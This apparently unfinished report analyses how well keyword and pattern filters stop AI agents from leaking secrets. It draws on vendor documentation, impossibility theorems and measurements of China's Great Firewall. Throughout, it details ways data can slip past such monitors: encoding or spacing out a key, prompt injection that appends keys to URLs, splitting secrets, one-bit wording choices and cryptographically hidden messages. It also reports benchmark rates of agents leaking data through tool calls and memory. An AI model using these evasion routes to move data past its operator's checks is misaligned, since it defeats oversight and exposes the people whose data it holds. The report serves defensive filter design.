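# Keyword and Pattern Filters on AI Agent Output: What Internet Censorship Research Predicts

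## What keyword and pattern filters on an AI agent's output do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as fetch web pages, send email, edit files and run code. For this work it often holds data that outsiders should not get, such as passwords, customer records or unpublished documents. The operator, who runs the agent and its safeguards, may therefore check what the agent writes before it is sent. One check that is easy to run is a lexical denylist, a list of words, strings or patterns that software looks for in a text. When it finds a match, it blocks the text, masks the matching part or raises a flag. (An allowlist instead names what may pass and blocks everything else.) Exfiltration is the movement of sensitive data to someone not entitled to it. This report examines how far a denylist can prevent exfiltration from an agent. Much of the evidence comes from research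 on the keyword filters that governments and companies use to censor the internet, which are an older use of the same technique.

### From output to verdict

A filter works only on text that somebody has routed through it, so the first step, capture, limits what the filter can catch and when. Some filters read the finished reply, while others read each request to a tool just before the tool runs. Waxell's *Output Egress Format Policy*, the vendor's manual for its agent filter, places the scan after the whole task has finished. The operator has to switch on a separate check for replies that reach the user while the model is still writing.

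The next step is normalisation, which converts text to one standard form before matching. A zero-width space inside a listed word is invisible to a reader, but it makes the word a different string to a computer. OpenAI's *Contains PII* documents a filter for personally identifiable information (PII), such as phone and card numbers, that cleans up full-width characters and zero-width spaces. An option, off by default, also checks text encoded in base64 (a reversible way of writing any data with 64 plain characters), hexadecimal or the percent-codes of web addresses. Converting all text to lower case helps match ordinary words but corrupts case-sensitive keys.

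The software then compares the text with its rules and acts on a match. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a filter with three settings. Blocking replaces the whole message with a fixed notice, masking replaces each match with a label such as {EMAIL}, and the third setting only reports matches. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, a guide for people who build agents, recommends masking for most data and blocking for passwords and private keys. It also recommends that operators log every decision, because a rise in detections can be a sign of an attack. These logs need protection too. In the AWS filter, for example, the trace of a masking decision contains the original value, and the log of requests to the model stores those requests unmasked.

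### Kinds of match

The simplest rule matches an exact string. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes such rules for profanity and gives competitors' names as another example. An operator can list a live password in the same way, but the filter then contains a readable copy of it.

A regular expression describes a family of strings, such as "these four characters, then 26 letters or digits". It can find keys the operator has never seen, if they have a recognisable shape. Access tokens from the code-hosting company GitHub used to be 40 hexadecimal characters, which made them indistinguishable from the identifiers that version-control software gives to saved changes. GitHub then added a fixed prefix such as "ghp_" to each new token, and expected this alone to bring the scanner's false positive rate down to 0.5%.

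Some data can also be checked by arithmetic. The last digit of a payment card number is a checksum, which the issuer computes from the other digits. To apply the Luhn rule, a filter starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must end in 0. One random number in ten passes, so the rule reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. Microsoft's *Credit card number* therefore treats 14 to 19 digits that pass Luhn as a low-confidence match, and raises the confidence if a card-related word or an expiry date appears within 300 characters. GitHub's tokens end in six characters that encode a 32-bit checksum, which a random string would pass about once in four billion tries.

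When a key has no known format, scanners test how random the string is, usually by calculating its Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up and the sum runs over all distinct characters. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, and a string of 32 different characters scores 5. *detect-secrets*, an open-source scanner from the review site Yelp, by default flags strings written in the base64 alphabet above 4.5 and hexadecimal strings above 3.0. As Yelp (2018) acknowledged when it presented the tool, this test misses weak passwords. "hunter2", for example, scores 2.8. The test also misses short passwords, because a string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, which is below 4.5 for 22 characters or fewer. For such cases, *detect-secrets* also has a rule that ignores the value and looks for telltale variable names. The scanner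 skips any line whose author has added a comment marking the secret as allowed, which is convenient but relies on the author being honest.

The last kind of match compares hashes. A hash function always turns the same text into the same short value, from which nobody can practically recover the text, so the operator can recognise sensitive data without storing them in the filter. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes this for tables of up to 100 million rows, such as a customer list. A pattern first picks out a candidate in the outgoing text, for example anything shaped like a social security number, and the software then compares the candidate's hash with the stored ones. Because the match must be exact, a small deviation in the text is enough to escape it. For whole documents, Microsoft's software makes a fingerprint of a blank form of at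 least 256 characters and looks for filled-in copies. The operator sets how much of the form must be present, between 30% and 90%, and a low setting brings more false alarms.

Commercial products combine these rules with other methods. AWS's filter, for example, finds names and addresses with a machine-learning model that uses context, and only the operator's regular expressions work as a denylist in the strict sense.

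### One key in four outputs

Suppose an invented company, Northwick, issues API keys, the passwords that one program presents to another. Each key consists of "nwk_", twenty random characters and a six-character checksum. An agent holds this one:

`nwk_7Qm2xVb9LrT4mH78ZbKd3fQy1W`

It might leave the agent verbatim, or with a space after every character ("n w k _ 7 Q m 2" and so on), or in base64, as

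`bndrXzdRbTJ4VmI5THJUNG1INzhaYktkM2ZReTFX`

or as a description in words: "november, whiskey, kilo, underscore, seven, capital quebec, mike, two", and on to the end. A recipient can rebuild the key from all four.

| Match type | Verbatim | Spaced out | Base64 | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Regular expression | caught | missed | missed | missed |
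| Regular expression and checksum | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Hash of the key | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Randomness above 4.5 | caught (4.64) | missed | caught (4.75) | missed |
| Exact string, after removing spaces and decoding base64 | caught | caught | caught | missed |

The randomness test does better than the more precise rules on base64 because the encoded key still looks random and even scores higher than the original. The margin is thin, though. If seven characters of this key occurred twice instead of four, the key would have scored 4.44 and passed the filter. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret*, which documents a commercial detector for encoded keys, lists an example that the detector misses because its random part is too short. Waxell's filter flags any base64-like run of 200 characters or more, which is five times the length of the encoded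 key here. An operator could lower the limit, but Waxell warns that even at 200 the rule flags long hashes and login tokens.

Normalisation lets the filter catch the spaced-out and encoded versions, but only because somebody anticipated spaces and base64. Hyphens between the characters would need another rule. The spelled-out version contains only ordinary words, so the operator needs a filter that assesses meaning, which has the same limits as any filter.

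Recall is the share of real leaks that a filter catches, precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent messages that it flags. Suppose the agent sends 96 innocent messages besides the four leaks, and six of those 96 contain random-looking file identifiers. The regular expression catches one of the four leaks and raises no false alarms, so its recall is 25%, its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is 0. The randomness test catches two leaks but also flags the six messages with file identifiers, so its recall is 50%, its precision is 25% (two of eight alarms) and its false positive rate is about 6%. Even a false positive rate that looks small can make a filter useless when leaks are rare. If the innocent traffic grows a hundredfold while the leaks stay at four, the randomness test's false positive rate stays the same, but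 it raises 600 false alarms and only two correct ones, so its precision drops to about 0.3%.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured detectors in this way on 1,000 pieces of text from agents that handled synthetic medical, financial, legal and corporate records. A search for planted marker strings had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.080. Adding patterns for structured data, such as social security and card numbers, raised recall to 0.180, which is a fairer figure for a pattern filter because the first search looked only for the markers. A language model that judged whether a text disclosed a protected fact had a recall of 0.926 and a false positive rate of 6.2%. The low recall of both searches reflects the kind of leaks in the sample. By the paper's count, 82% of detected leaks were paraphrases, such as a balance that "exceeds $50,000" in place of the exact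 sum. People and models seldom paraphrase an API key by accident, so pattern filters may do much better on keys.

### Where an agent's data can leave

A chatbot has one obvious exit, the reply. An agent has more, and each of them is an output channel:

- the reply to the user;
- messages to other agents that share the task;
- tool arguments, meaning what the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the body of an email or a search query;
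- the web addresses it opens;
- files it writes, and commits, the saved changes to a body of code;
- memory that it keeps for later sessions;
- logs of what it did.

A filter on the final reply covers only the first of these. Web addresses are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page sends its full address to the site, and that sites commonly record these addresses. Northwick's key could be added to the end of an address while the user reads a harmless summary of the page. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) adds retrieved passages and echoed tool results to the places where private data can surface.

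The suppliers' documentation confirms the gap. AWS's sensitive-information filter does not check tool arguments, so an email address that the model passes to a file-writing tool goes through unmasked. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, output checks in its agent software run only for the agent that produces the final output, and developers must attach checks to individual tools separately. GitHub, by contrast, filters at the tool. GitHub (2025) announced that its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, scans all tool inputs bound for public repositories and blocks exposed secrets by default, though the user can usually override the block.

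El Yagoubi and colleagues measured the leaks that a reply filter misses. On a set of tasks without any attacker, a sanitiser cut leaks in the final reply from 48% of runs to 1%, but leaks in messages between agents and in shared memory stayed at 31%. Across all 4,979 runs of the benchmark, 41.7% had a clean reply and a leak in one of those internal channels, which is about three in five of the runs that leaked at all. These figures need some care because the models date from 2024 and the benchmark counts it as a leak when one agent passes another a field that the task did not require, even if nothing leaves the company. Leaks through tool arguments are closer to exfiltration. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents forwarded sensitive data to outside services this way in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model.

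Moving the filter to the agents' internal messages and memory helps. When the researchers applied masking there in 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks that the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. However, the filter had an exact specification of which fields were sensitive and which of them each task needed, which few operators have.

### Who is trying to get the data out

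The same filter can work well or be nearly worthless, depending on who writes the text (the sender) and what the sender wants. In an accidental leak, an agent might paste a whole customer record into a support ticket or leave a working key in a configuration file. No one has a reason to disguise the data, so they usually appear in their normal form, which is where patterns work best. Accidental leaks are also common. *AgentLeak* found leaks in final replies in 26.6% of runs without an attacker and 26.8% of runs under strong attack; for messages between agents, the figures were 69.3% and 66.3%. The benchmark's attack success rate of 79.9% counts every run under attack in which a field got out, so it doesn't separate leaks caused by the attack from accidental ones.

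In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment, and the model follows it as an instruction. GitHub gives as a reason for its tool filter that such text can trick an agent into pasting credentials into a tool call. The agent has no purpose of its own in sending them, but the attacker can specify their form ("encode the key and add it to this address") and decode them on arrival. The attacker may get only one attempt and may never learn why it failed. To counter prompt injection, OpenAI checks for information from the conversation that is about to reach a third party. It then either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it and tells the agent to find another way.

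In the remaining situation, the user is trying to get the data. For example, a customer might want a support agent to reveal its hidden instructions or another customer's file. This user sees each refusal and can keep trying, asking for the answer backwards, in French or one letter at a time, until something passes the filter. This makes the user an adaptive sender, meaning someone who changes the text in response to what the filter blocks. A misled agent can act almost like an adaptive sender if the software reports each block to it and it tries again.

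### Why censorship research bears on this

Censors have faced adaptive senders for more than twenty years, in far greater numbers than any operator of agents has, and outsiders have measured the results. The best-known case is the Great Firewall, the set of systems China uses to filter internet traffic at its borders. It blocks some addresses and gives false answers when a computer looks up certain site names. It has also searched unencrypted traffic for listed words and, on a match, sent forged messages that make both computers drop the connection. Researchers could therefore send a candidate word across the border, see whether the connection dropped, and reconstruct parts of the list without the censor's cooperation. Others have done similar work on chat programs and search engines, and on the substitute words that Chinese writers invent to get past their filters. Operators of AI agents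 rarely open their filters to this kind of outside testing. The comparison is imperfect because a censor mostly wants to suppress a subject, which people can discuss in endless ways, while an operator often wants to hold back one particular string. But that string can also take many forms, as Northwick's key shows.

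## What theory says a text filter can guarantee

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but it may also pass them to its owner. The customer could complain about a wrong answer, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can send information only to the customer. The operator of an AI agent is in the customer's position, with a language model in place of the borrowed program.

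Lampson listed routes by which the data could escape. The program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later, or encode it in the amount charged on a bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce the billing leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. Other routes are not meant to carry information. For example, the program could alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and another program could read the pattern from the machine's speed. Lampson called these routes covert channels. Work on AI agents now also uses the term for data hidden in the wording or spacing of an ordinary message, which is closer to Lampson's bill.

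Total isolation would prevent leaks, but few useful programs can run that way. Lampson's alternative was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into channels that could leak information. For instance, the customer would work out the bill. Under the same rule, an agent's operator would have to write the agent's replies. A less demanding option, if the customer can accept some leakage, is to limit how much information each channel can carry.

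According to information theory, if a filter lets through N different messages that the receiver can tell apart, one message carries at most log₂ N bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies this bound to a server that runs a language model. Under the paper's assumptions, a sender who tries to smuggle data out either gets caught or is limited to a rate that depends on the logarithm of the number of outputs the checks accept. Because the bound is logarithmic, a denylist that blocked 99% of all possible messages would lower the capacity of each remaining message by only about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). To reduce the capacity to a few bits, the operator has to permit only a handful of messages, which is what an allowlist does.

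### Rules about strings and rules about meaning

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves when a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every other one. For a model that can produce any text, such a filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm gives the right verdict on every text in finite time.

One half of the proof is immediate, since the operator can use an algorithm that decides the policy as the filter. For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a text is forbidden. They can search through prompts and the model's random choices until the model produces that text, then check whether the filter blocks it. This search is an algorithm that decides the policy. A list of banned phrases is decidable, and software can check for all of them in a single pass through the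 text.

A denylist can therefore guarantee that no listed string leaves through the channel it scans. But the operator wants to guarantee that no outsider can work out the key from what leaves. The impossibility results concern policies like this one, which depend on what a text means or does.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) base their first argument in *LLM Censorship* on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run an arbitrary calculation and send out the key when the calculation finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly would also determine whether any given calculation ever finishes, which Alan Turing had proved no algorithm can do. So no filter can correctly determine, for every script an agent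 might write, whether it would leak the key. Amer and colleagues add that for an undecidable policy like this one, a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many harmless texts.

The theorem has less force in practice than this suggests. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many forbidden ones, and a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous table. (No single algorithm can produce the right table for every length, so this is little help to anyone who has to build one.)

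Operators can also choose a policy that is easier to enforce. "This script must not contact an outside server in its first million steps" is decidable, because the operator can run the script in isolation for that many steps and watch. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly if it observes every action of the running program and can stop each one in time. An operator could enforce "never connect to an unlisted address" this way. The difficulty returns when the forbidden action is sending a text with a certain meaning, because the monitor then has to judge the text. Information-flow control is one attempt to avoid that judgement by tracking where data came from.

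### Reversible rewriting

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* also holds for texts of limited length. An encrypted copy of a forbidden text should count as forbidden too if the recipient can decrypt it, since the same content arrives. Encryption is one kind of reversible rewriting, and for any permitted text, some reversible rewriting turns a forbidden text into it. Without information about which rewritings the recipient can undo, a filter cannot rule out that a harmless-looking text is a forbidden one in disguise. It would therefore have to block every text to be certain of stopping all the disguised ones.

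The proof assumes that the model can carry out whatever rewriting the user describes. In 2023, models often made mistakes in such tasks, but an agent that can run code can apply any standard encoding without error. The proof also assumes that the filter checks only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say that their result does not cover a filter that also checks the input, where an instruction to encode the reply might be visible.

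The argument's larger weakness is that it requires certainty, so every text is suspect if any conceivable code could connect it to forbidden content. A filter can't rule out that "See you at noon" is a coded message, but it will be right nearly every time it passes that sentence.

An operator might still try to anticipate the likely disguises. Suppose the sender can replace each of the twenty random characters in Northwick's key with any of three look-alikes. Every position then has four options, so the key has 4²⁰ spellings, or about 1.1 trillion. That is too many to list, but the operator can instead normalise the text with a table that converts each look-alike back to the original character. The table needs at most 60 entries, and a single comparison then catches every spelling. However, one substitute that isn't in the table, used in just one position, still gets the key past an exact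 match.

Encodings are harder to undo because a sender can encode text that is already encoded. With 10 decoders, there are 10 ways to undo one layer, 100 ways to undo two and 1,000 ways to undo three. That makes 1,110 decodings for each stretch of text that might be encoded, and a fourth layer adds 10,000. The filter also has to find where the encoded text begins and ends. A 1,000-character message contains 500,500 possible stretches, so searching all of them through three layers would take about 556 million decodings. Real software needs far fewer, since most stretches are not valid input for most decoders. It can also block any text that still looks encoded after one or two layers have been decoded. Neither shortcut helps against a private code whose output looks like ordinary prose, because none of the 10 decoders can undo it.

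### Splitting the secret

A sender can also divide forbidden content into parts that the filter permits. Glukhov and colleagues call requests for such parts mosaic prompts. One of their examples is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what somebody types. One part saves keystrokes to a file and another sends a file by email, and both have legitimate uses. A user can ask for each part in a separate conversation and then combine them. A filter that judges one output at a time may pass every part, even if it would recognise the finished program.

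The user has to know how the parts fit together, which the paper acknowledges is a real limit. Getting single letters out of a model doesn't help someone who would need to know the whole text to arrange them. This limit is weaker for a key than for a program, because the receiver of a key only has to put the pieces in order.

In the most extreme version, the filter permits just two replies. The secret can still leak if the model can convert it into bits and the user can ask for one bit at a time, because one reply can stand for 0 and the other for 1. An agent can leak a secret the same way by choosing between two acceptable wordings of a routine message. Each message carries one bit, so a 128-bit secret, a common size for cryptographic keys, leaks in 128 messages. With four acceptable wordings, it leaks in 64. The random part of Northwick's key is twenty characters drawn from 62 letters and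 digits, which is just over 119 bits, so it would leak in 120 messages with two wordings. A longer denylist does not help, because the operator wants to permit every one of these messages.

Glukhov and colleagues describe an exception in which output must match one of a small set of approved templates, such as a notice that a certain person requests a meeting on a certain date. An encrypted secret would almost never match one by chance. If the operator also restricts requests to templates and makes the model's choices predictable, a lookup table can replace the model, and the operator can check every entry. These restrictions make the system much less useful. If the sender can still choose freely among 16 templates, each message can carry four bits, and any blank the sender fills in can carry more.

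### Filters with limited computing time

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) start with any language model whose outputs vary enough and construct a second model, about as fast, that produces harmful outputs. They prove that no efficient output filter can distinguish these from the first model's outputs, even if the filter uses more computing time than the model.

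At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and software then picks one using random numbers. In this construction, the second model takes these numbers from an encrypted message instead. Well-encrypted data look random, so the text has the same style and statistics as the model's ordinary text. Someone who knows the probabilities can recover the numbers from the text.

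Ball and colleagues hide the message from the filter with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the version they use, the solver must repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. The creator can take a shortcut because they know the primes, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

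The theorem thus depends on a widely accepted but unproved assumption about these puzzles and on a model built for the purpose. It defines harm as whatever an imaginary judge, the harmfulness oracle, labels harmful, and neither the model nor the filter can consult this judge. The result fits exfiltration poorly because the oracle can solve puzzles that would take any real recipient far too long, and a leak is only useful to a recipient who can read it.

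Another theorem in the same paper comes closer. It assumes that the sender and the model share a secret key, so the model can decrypt the message at once, while a filter without the key cannot detect it in any practical amount of time. Ball and colleagues prove this for prompts, but the same way of hiding a message should also work for a model's output if the recipient has the key and can reproduce the model's probabilities.

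The paper acknowledges that its models behave in a contrived way, but notes that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a fair warning to anyone who runs a model from a supplier they don't trust. It is less relevant to prompt injection, because text planted in a web page does not normally change the software that draws the random numbers.

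### What a filter can still achieve

All these arguments concern the worst case, in which a sender can disguise the data and, for a leak, a receiver knows how to recover them. Both conditions may hold in a secret-guarding competition, where a player tries to coax a password out of a model. Neither holds in an accidental leak, so the arguments don't predict how many accidental leaks a filter will catch.

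These results also allow for a low error rate in everyday use. The theorem of Amer and colleagues is about how many texts a filter gets wrong, and those texts may almost never occur. They show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and blocks harmless messages as rarely as the operator likes. It passes the harmless texts among those that make up nearly all the traffic and blocks everything else. The proof shows only that such a filter exists, and for an undecidable policy, no general method can build one for every set of common texts.

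A filter's good average performance does not protect against an attacker who deliberately picks the cases it misses. If a share α of uses are attacks, a share σ of attacks succeed and each success costs at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. For example, if one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each leak costs $100,000, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however well the filter handles the other uses.

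A filter can still slow a leak from a capable sender. If it rewrites messages so that the receiver reads the one bit hidden in each message correctly only three times in four, each message carries 1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits, and a 128-bit secret needs roughly 680 messages instead of 128. Lampson pointed out that such noise cannot stop a leak entirely, because a suitable code gets the data through as long as the receiver can detect any effect.

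Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, prove a general form of this trade-off, in which the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals. They tested the prediction on seven language models, with attacks that included extracting a model's hidden instructions. For attackers who adapted to each reply, halving the information roughly doubled the number of queries. These attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the model's scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. The experiments used no word lists, so they support the inverse relationship but don't show how much any particular filter slows a leak.

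Whether delaying a leak is enough depends on how long the secret stays sensitive. At one bit a day, a 128-bit key takes more than four months to leak, and the operator may have replaced it by then, but a patient's diagnosis would still be sensitive.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a working monitor based on this idea, built into Metere's own agent software. The monitor removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts data fields in a fixed order. Other stages can standardise spacing and synonyms or release messages at regular intervals. The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. A run of base64 counts as six bits per character, so the encoded Northwick key would use up 240 bits. Once the budget runs out, the monitor can delay or block further suspicious messages.

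To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hid bits in messages and others that tried to recover them. With the default settings, the monitor reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average. It closed the channels that used invisible or look-alike characters. It flagged those that used spacing, punctuation, synonyms or base64 every time, but left them fully open. The default is lenient because stronger rewriting can damage legitimate messages. With every stage enforced, the monitor reduced the capacity by 100%.

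That figure applies to the hiding methods tested. A sender could encode information in wording choices that the synonym rules don't cover, and the budget would not help much, because choosing between two ordinary sentences does not look suspicious. A plain limit on the number of messages avoids this problem but also slows legitimate work. As Metere notes, an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Although one bit of a 128-bit key is useless to a thief, one bit is enough to reveal whether a company has accepted a takeover offer.

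## Measurements of keyword filtering on China's network border

Only measurement can show how often a real filter misses an undisguised word on its blocklist. Researchers have measured this on China's Great Firewall since at least 2006.

### How to test a filter from outside

When a browser requests a page over HTTP, the web's original unencrypted protocol, the request contains the page's address as readable text. A tester abroad can therefore add a word to test, such as "?falun" for the banned religious movement Falun Gong, to the address of an ordinary, harmless Chinese website. If the firewall responds with a forged reset, the standard signal to drop a connection, the tester repeats the request with a harmless word. If that request gets a normal reply, the first word probably triggered the reset.

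*Ignoring the Great Firewall of China* (Clayton, Murdoch and Watson, 2006) showed that the resets did not come from the website. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one. Packets from the Chinese server reached Cambridge with the counter at 39, while the resets arrived at 47, so the resets had probably started eight routers closer. The evidence suggested that the firewall inspected a copy of each packet while the original travelled on. When Clayton and colleagues set both computers to ignore resets, the firewall still detected the keyword and sent 28 resets, but the whole page arrived. A filter on an agent has the same weakness if it flags a message only after it has been sent.

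A single test of a word can be wrong in two ways. After a match, the firewall also disrupts harmless requests between the same two computers, for about 20 minutes on average in 2006 and for 90 seconds in the studies of 2007 and 2021, so a tester who doesn't wait will record harmless words as forbidden. The firewall can also miss a listed word, and repeating the test makes this error less likely. If the firewall catches a word only half the time, the chance that it misses the word in all of ten independent tests is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

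### Early measurements

Clayton and colleagues sent "?falun" from 256 neighbouring addresses every hour for ten days. About two-thirds of the requests triggered a block at first, rising to nearly all after 110 hours. They thought the equipment had most likely lacked the capacity to inspect everything initially.

Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007), in *ConceptDoppler*, found two further kinds of gap. For three days in February 2007, they alternated a forbidden word with an innocent one in requests to Yahoo's Chinese site. At some times of day, the filter missed more than a quarter of the forbidden requests, possibly because the network was busy. They also sent a forbidden word to 296 Chinese web servers over two weeks. For 84 of them, about 28%, they never received a reset, apparently because the routes to those servers had no filter. Only 29.6% of the filtering they observed took place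 at the first router inside China, and some happened as many as 13 routers in, so a packet could easily take a path that avoided it.

The same study also looked for unknown entries on the list. Because nobody can test every word in a language, Crandall and colleagues chose terms with latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that treats words as related if they occur in similar documents. They applied it to the link texts in 94,863 Chinese Wikipedia articles. Starting from twelve concepts, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Taiwan and tsunamis, they tested the 2,500 terms most closely related to each and found 122 that the firewall blocked. The method worked much better than testing random terms, which found four blocked terms in 2,500, but its results varied by starting concept. The newspaper *Epoch Times* led to 37 blocked terms, the most of any concept, while the name of Falun Gong's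 founder led to none.

Some of the 122 keywords were clearly accidents. The Chinese name for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia ends in two characters that sound like "falen", and those two characters alone triggered a reset. The researchers suspected that the censors had listed them because people were writing "Falun" with similar-sounding characters. If so, the attempt to catch disguised spellings of "Falun" also blocked pages about the German state. This is an example of collateral damage, the innocent traffic a censor has to block to stop the forbidden traffic.

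### What the firewall read

In *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed account of the word filter. They rented servers in three mainland cities, in Hong Kong and in several other countries, and wrote software that could put a word in any part of a web request. For five days they sent 15 words that the firewall consistently blocked, placing each word in one part of the request at a time. They sent each word as plain text, in percent-encoding and in the form web standards prescribe for that part.

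| Part of the request | Plain text | Percent-encoded | Prescribed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path (the address after the site name) | detected | detected | detected (percent-encoding) |
| Host header (the site name) | detected | detected | missed (encoded domain name) |
| Cookie | missed | missed | missed (quoted-printable) |
| Custom header | missed | missed | missed (base64) |
| Body (such as a submitted form) | missed | missed | missed (plain text) |

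"Detected" here means detected most of the time. On average, about 25% of requests with a forbidden word in the path or the site name got through, and 1–3% of innocent requests triggered the filter. As in the Northwick example, most alarms would be false if forbidden requests were rare. If one request in 1,000 were forbidden, at most 7% of blocks would be correct. The test traffic was artificial, however, so the rates for ordinary users may differ.

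Browsers have to percent-encode Chinese characters in a path, so a filter that could not decode them would miss ordinary requests as well as disguised ones. Browsers also convert Chinese site names into a code that begins with "xn--". The firewall read these names in plain text but not in this code, which is clear evidence that it lacked a decoder for it. The evidence on base64 and quoted-printable, an email encoding, is weaker. Rambert and colleagues conclude that the firewall does not decode them, but by the paper's description they used these encodings in the custom header and the cookie, where even plain text passed. A filter that ignored those headers altogether would have given the same result.

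The firewall also matched strings without regard to where a name begins or ends. It blocked falundafa.org, a Falun Gong site, and the nonexistent enfalundafa.org and falundafa.orgaa, but let falundafa.net through.

### What was on the list

Rambert and colleagues discovered by accident that the firewall blocked more terms when the English word "search" appeared in the address. Such a rule, which applies only when a message contains several listed strings, is called a keyword combination. Of 451 terms that an earlier researcher had found blocked in 2014, the firewall still consistently blocked 15 on their own and another 63 only in combination with "search". The two parts could be more than 32,000 characters apart. The researchers then tried the other 10,000 most common English words and three Chinese words for searching, but none had the same effect. They suggest that the censors wanted to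 keep people from looking for certain subjects, or to save inspection capacity. A tester who never tried "search" would have found only 15 of these 78 blocked terms.

Testing can also make a keyword list look longer than it is. In tests from one server in Beijing, 1,221 terms taken from the word lists of Chinese chat apps triggered the firewall. An algorithm that repeatedly shortened and retested these terms found that 68 substrings were responsible for all 1,221. The two characters for "June Fourth", the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, accounted for more than half of the terms. A censor can therefore block many phrases with a short list, as long as writers keep using the same core words.

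Of the 451 terms from 2014, 78 (17%) were still on the list. Most of these concerned permanently sensitive topics, such as Tiananmen and software for getting around the firewall, while newer entries included "Coronavirus" and "Remdesivir". Rambert and colleagues also repeated their tests weekly for a month. The median weekly change across their test computers was 270 additions and 400 removals, or 440 and 680 including entries that required "search".

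These weekly figures probably overstate how often anyone edited the list. The Guangzhou computer detected one or two changes in the whole month, while those in Beijing detected tens per week, the one in Shanghai hundreds and the one in Pittsburgh almost 1,000. Yet in the main tests, the mainland computers had found nearly the same set of forbidden words. If the censors had been making hundreds of edits a week to a shared list, the Guangzhou computer should have detected them too. Some of the apparent turnover may instead come from traffic taking a different route or equipment temporarily failing to filter, both of which the paper mentions as possible reasons for differences between routes. The change since 2014 is much better evidence that a word list needs regular maintenance.

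### Three reasons for a miss

These studies point to three separate reasons why a listed word gets through, and each has a different remedy.

A word may also pass through a channel that the filter does not read. In 2021, the firewall did not inspect cookies, submitted forms or any traffic on some routes. Rambert and colleagues also found no sign that it inspected the web pages that servers sent back. In preliminary tests, it ignored the same words in two older text protocols, telnet and the chat system IRC. Adding words to the filter's list does not close these channels, and a sender who finds one can use it every time. Agent filters that check only the final reply have the same kind of gap.

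The filter may also read the right channel but fail to restore the text to a form it can match, as with the encoded site names. In 2006, splitting a word across two packets was enough to get it past the firewall, which checked each packet separately. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) reports that the firewall's operators have since fixed failures to reassemble fragmented packets. An operator can repair such a gap once someone notices it, but the repair covers only the form of text it was made for.

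Finally, the filter may be overloaded. The daily rhythm that Crandall and colleagues saw suggests this, but other things also change with the time of day. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues tested the idea on the firewall's filter for QUIC, a newer web protocol that takes more computing to inspect. In November 2024, this filter blocked the largest share of forbidden connections in the early morning and the smallest during the day. When the researchers sent it extra QUIC traffic, a larger share of forbidden connections got through. Control traffic between the same places still arrived, so the network was not overloaded.

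A sender can exploit random misses by trying again. If each request has a 25% chance of getting through, independently of the others, at least one of five attempts succeeds 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). After each block, the sender has to wait out a penalty of only 90 seconds. The firewall is prone to such misses because it inspects copies of packets that are already on their way. A filter that holds each message until it has finished checking would not miss messages under load, but it would delay them.

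### What these tests cannot show

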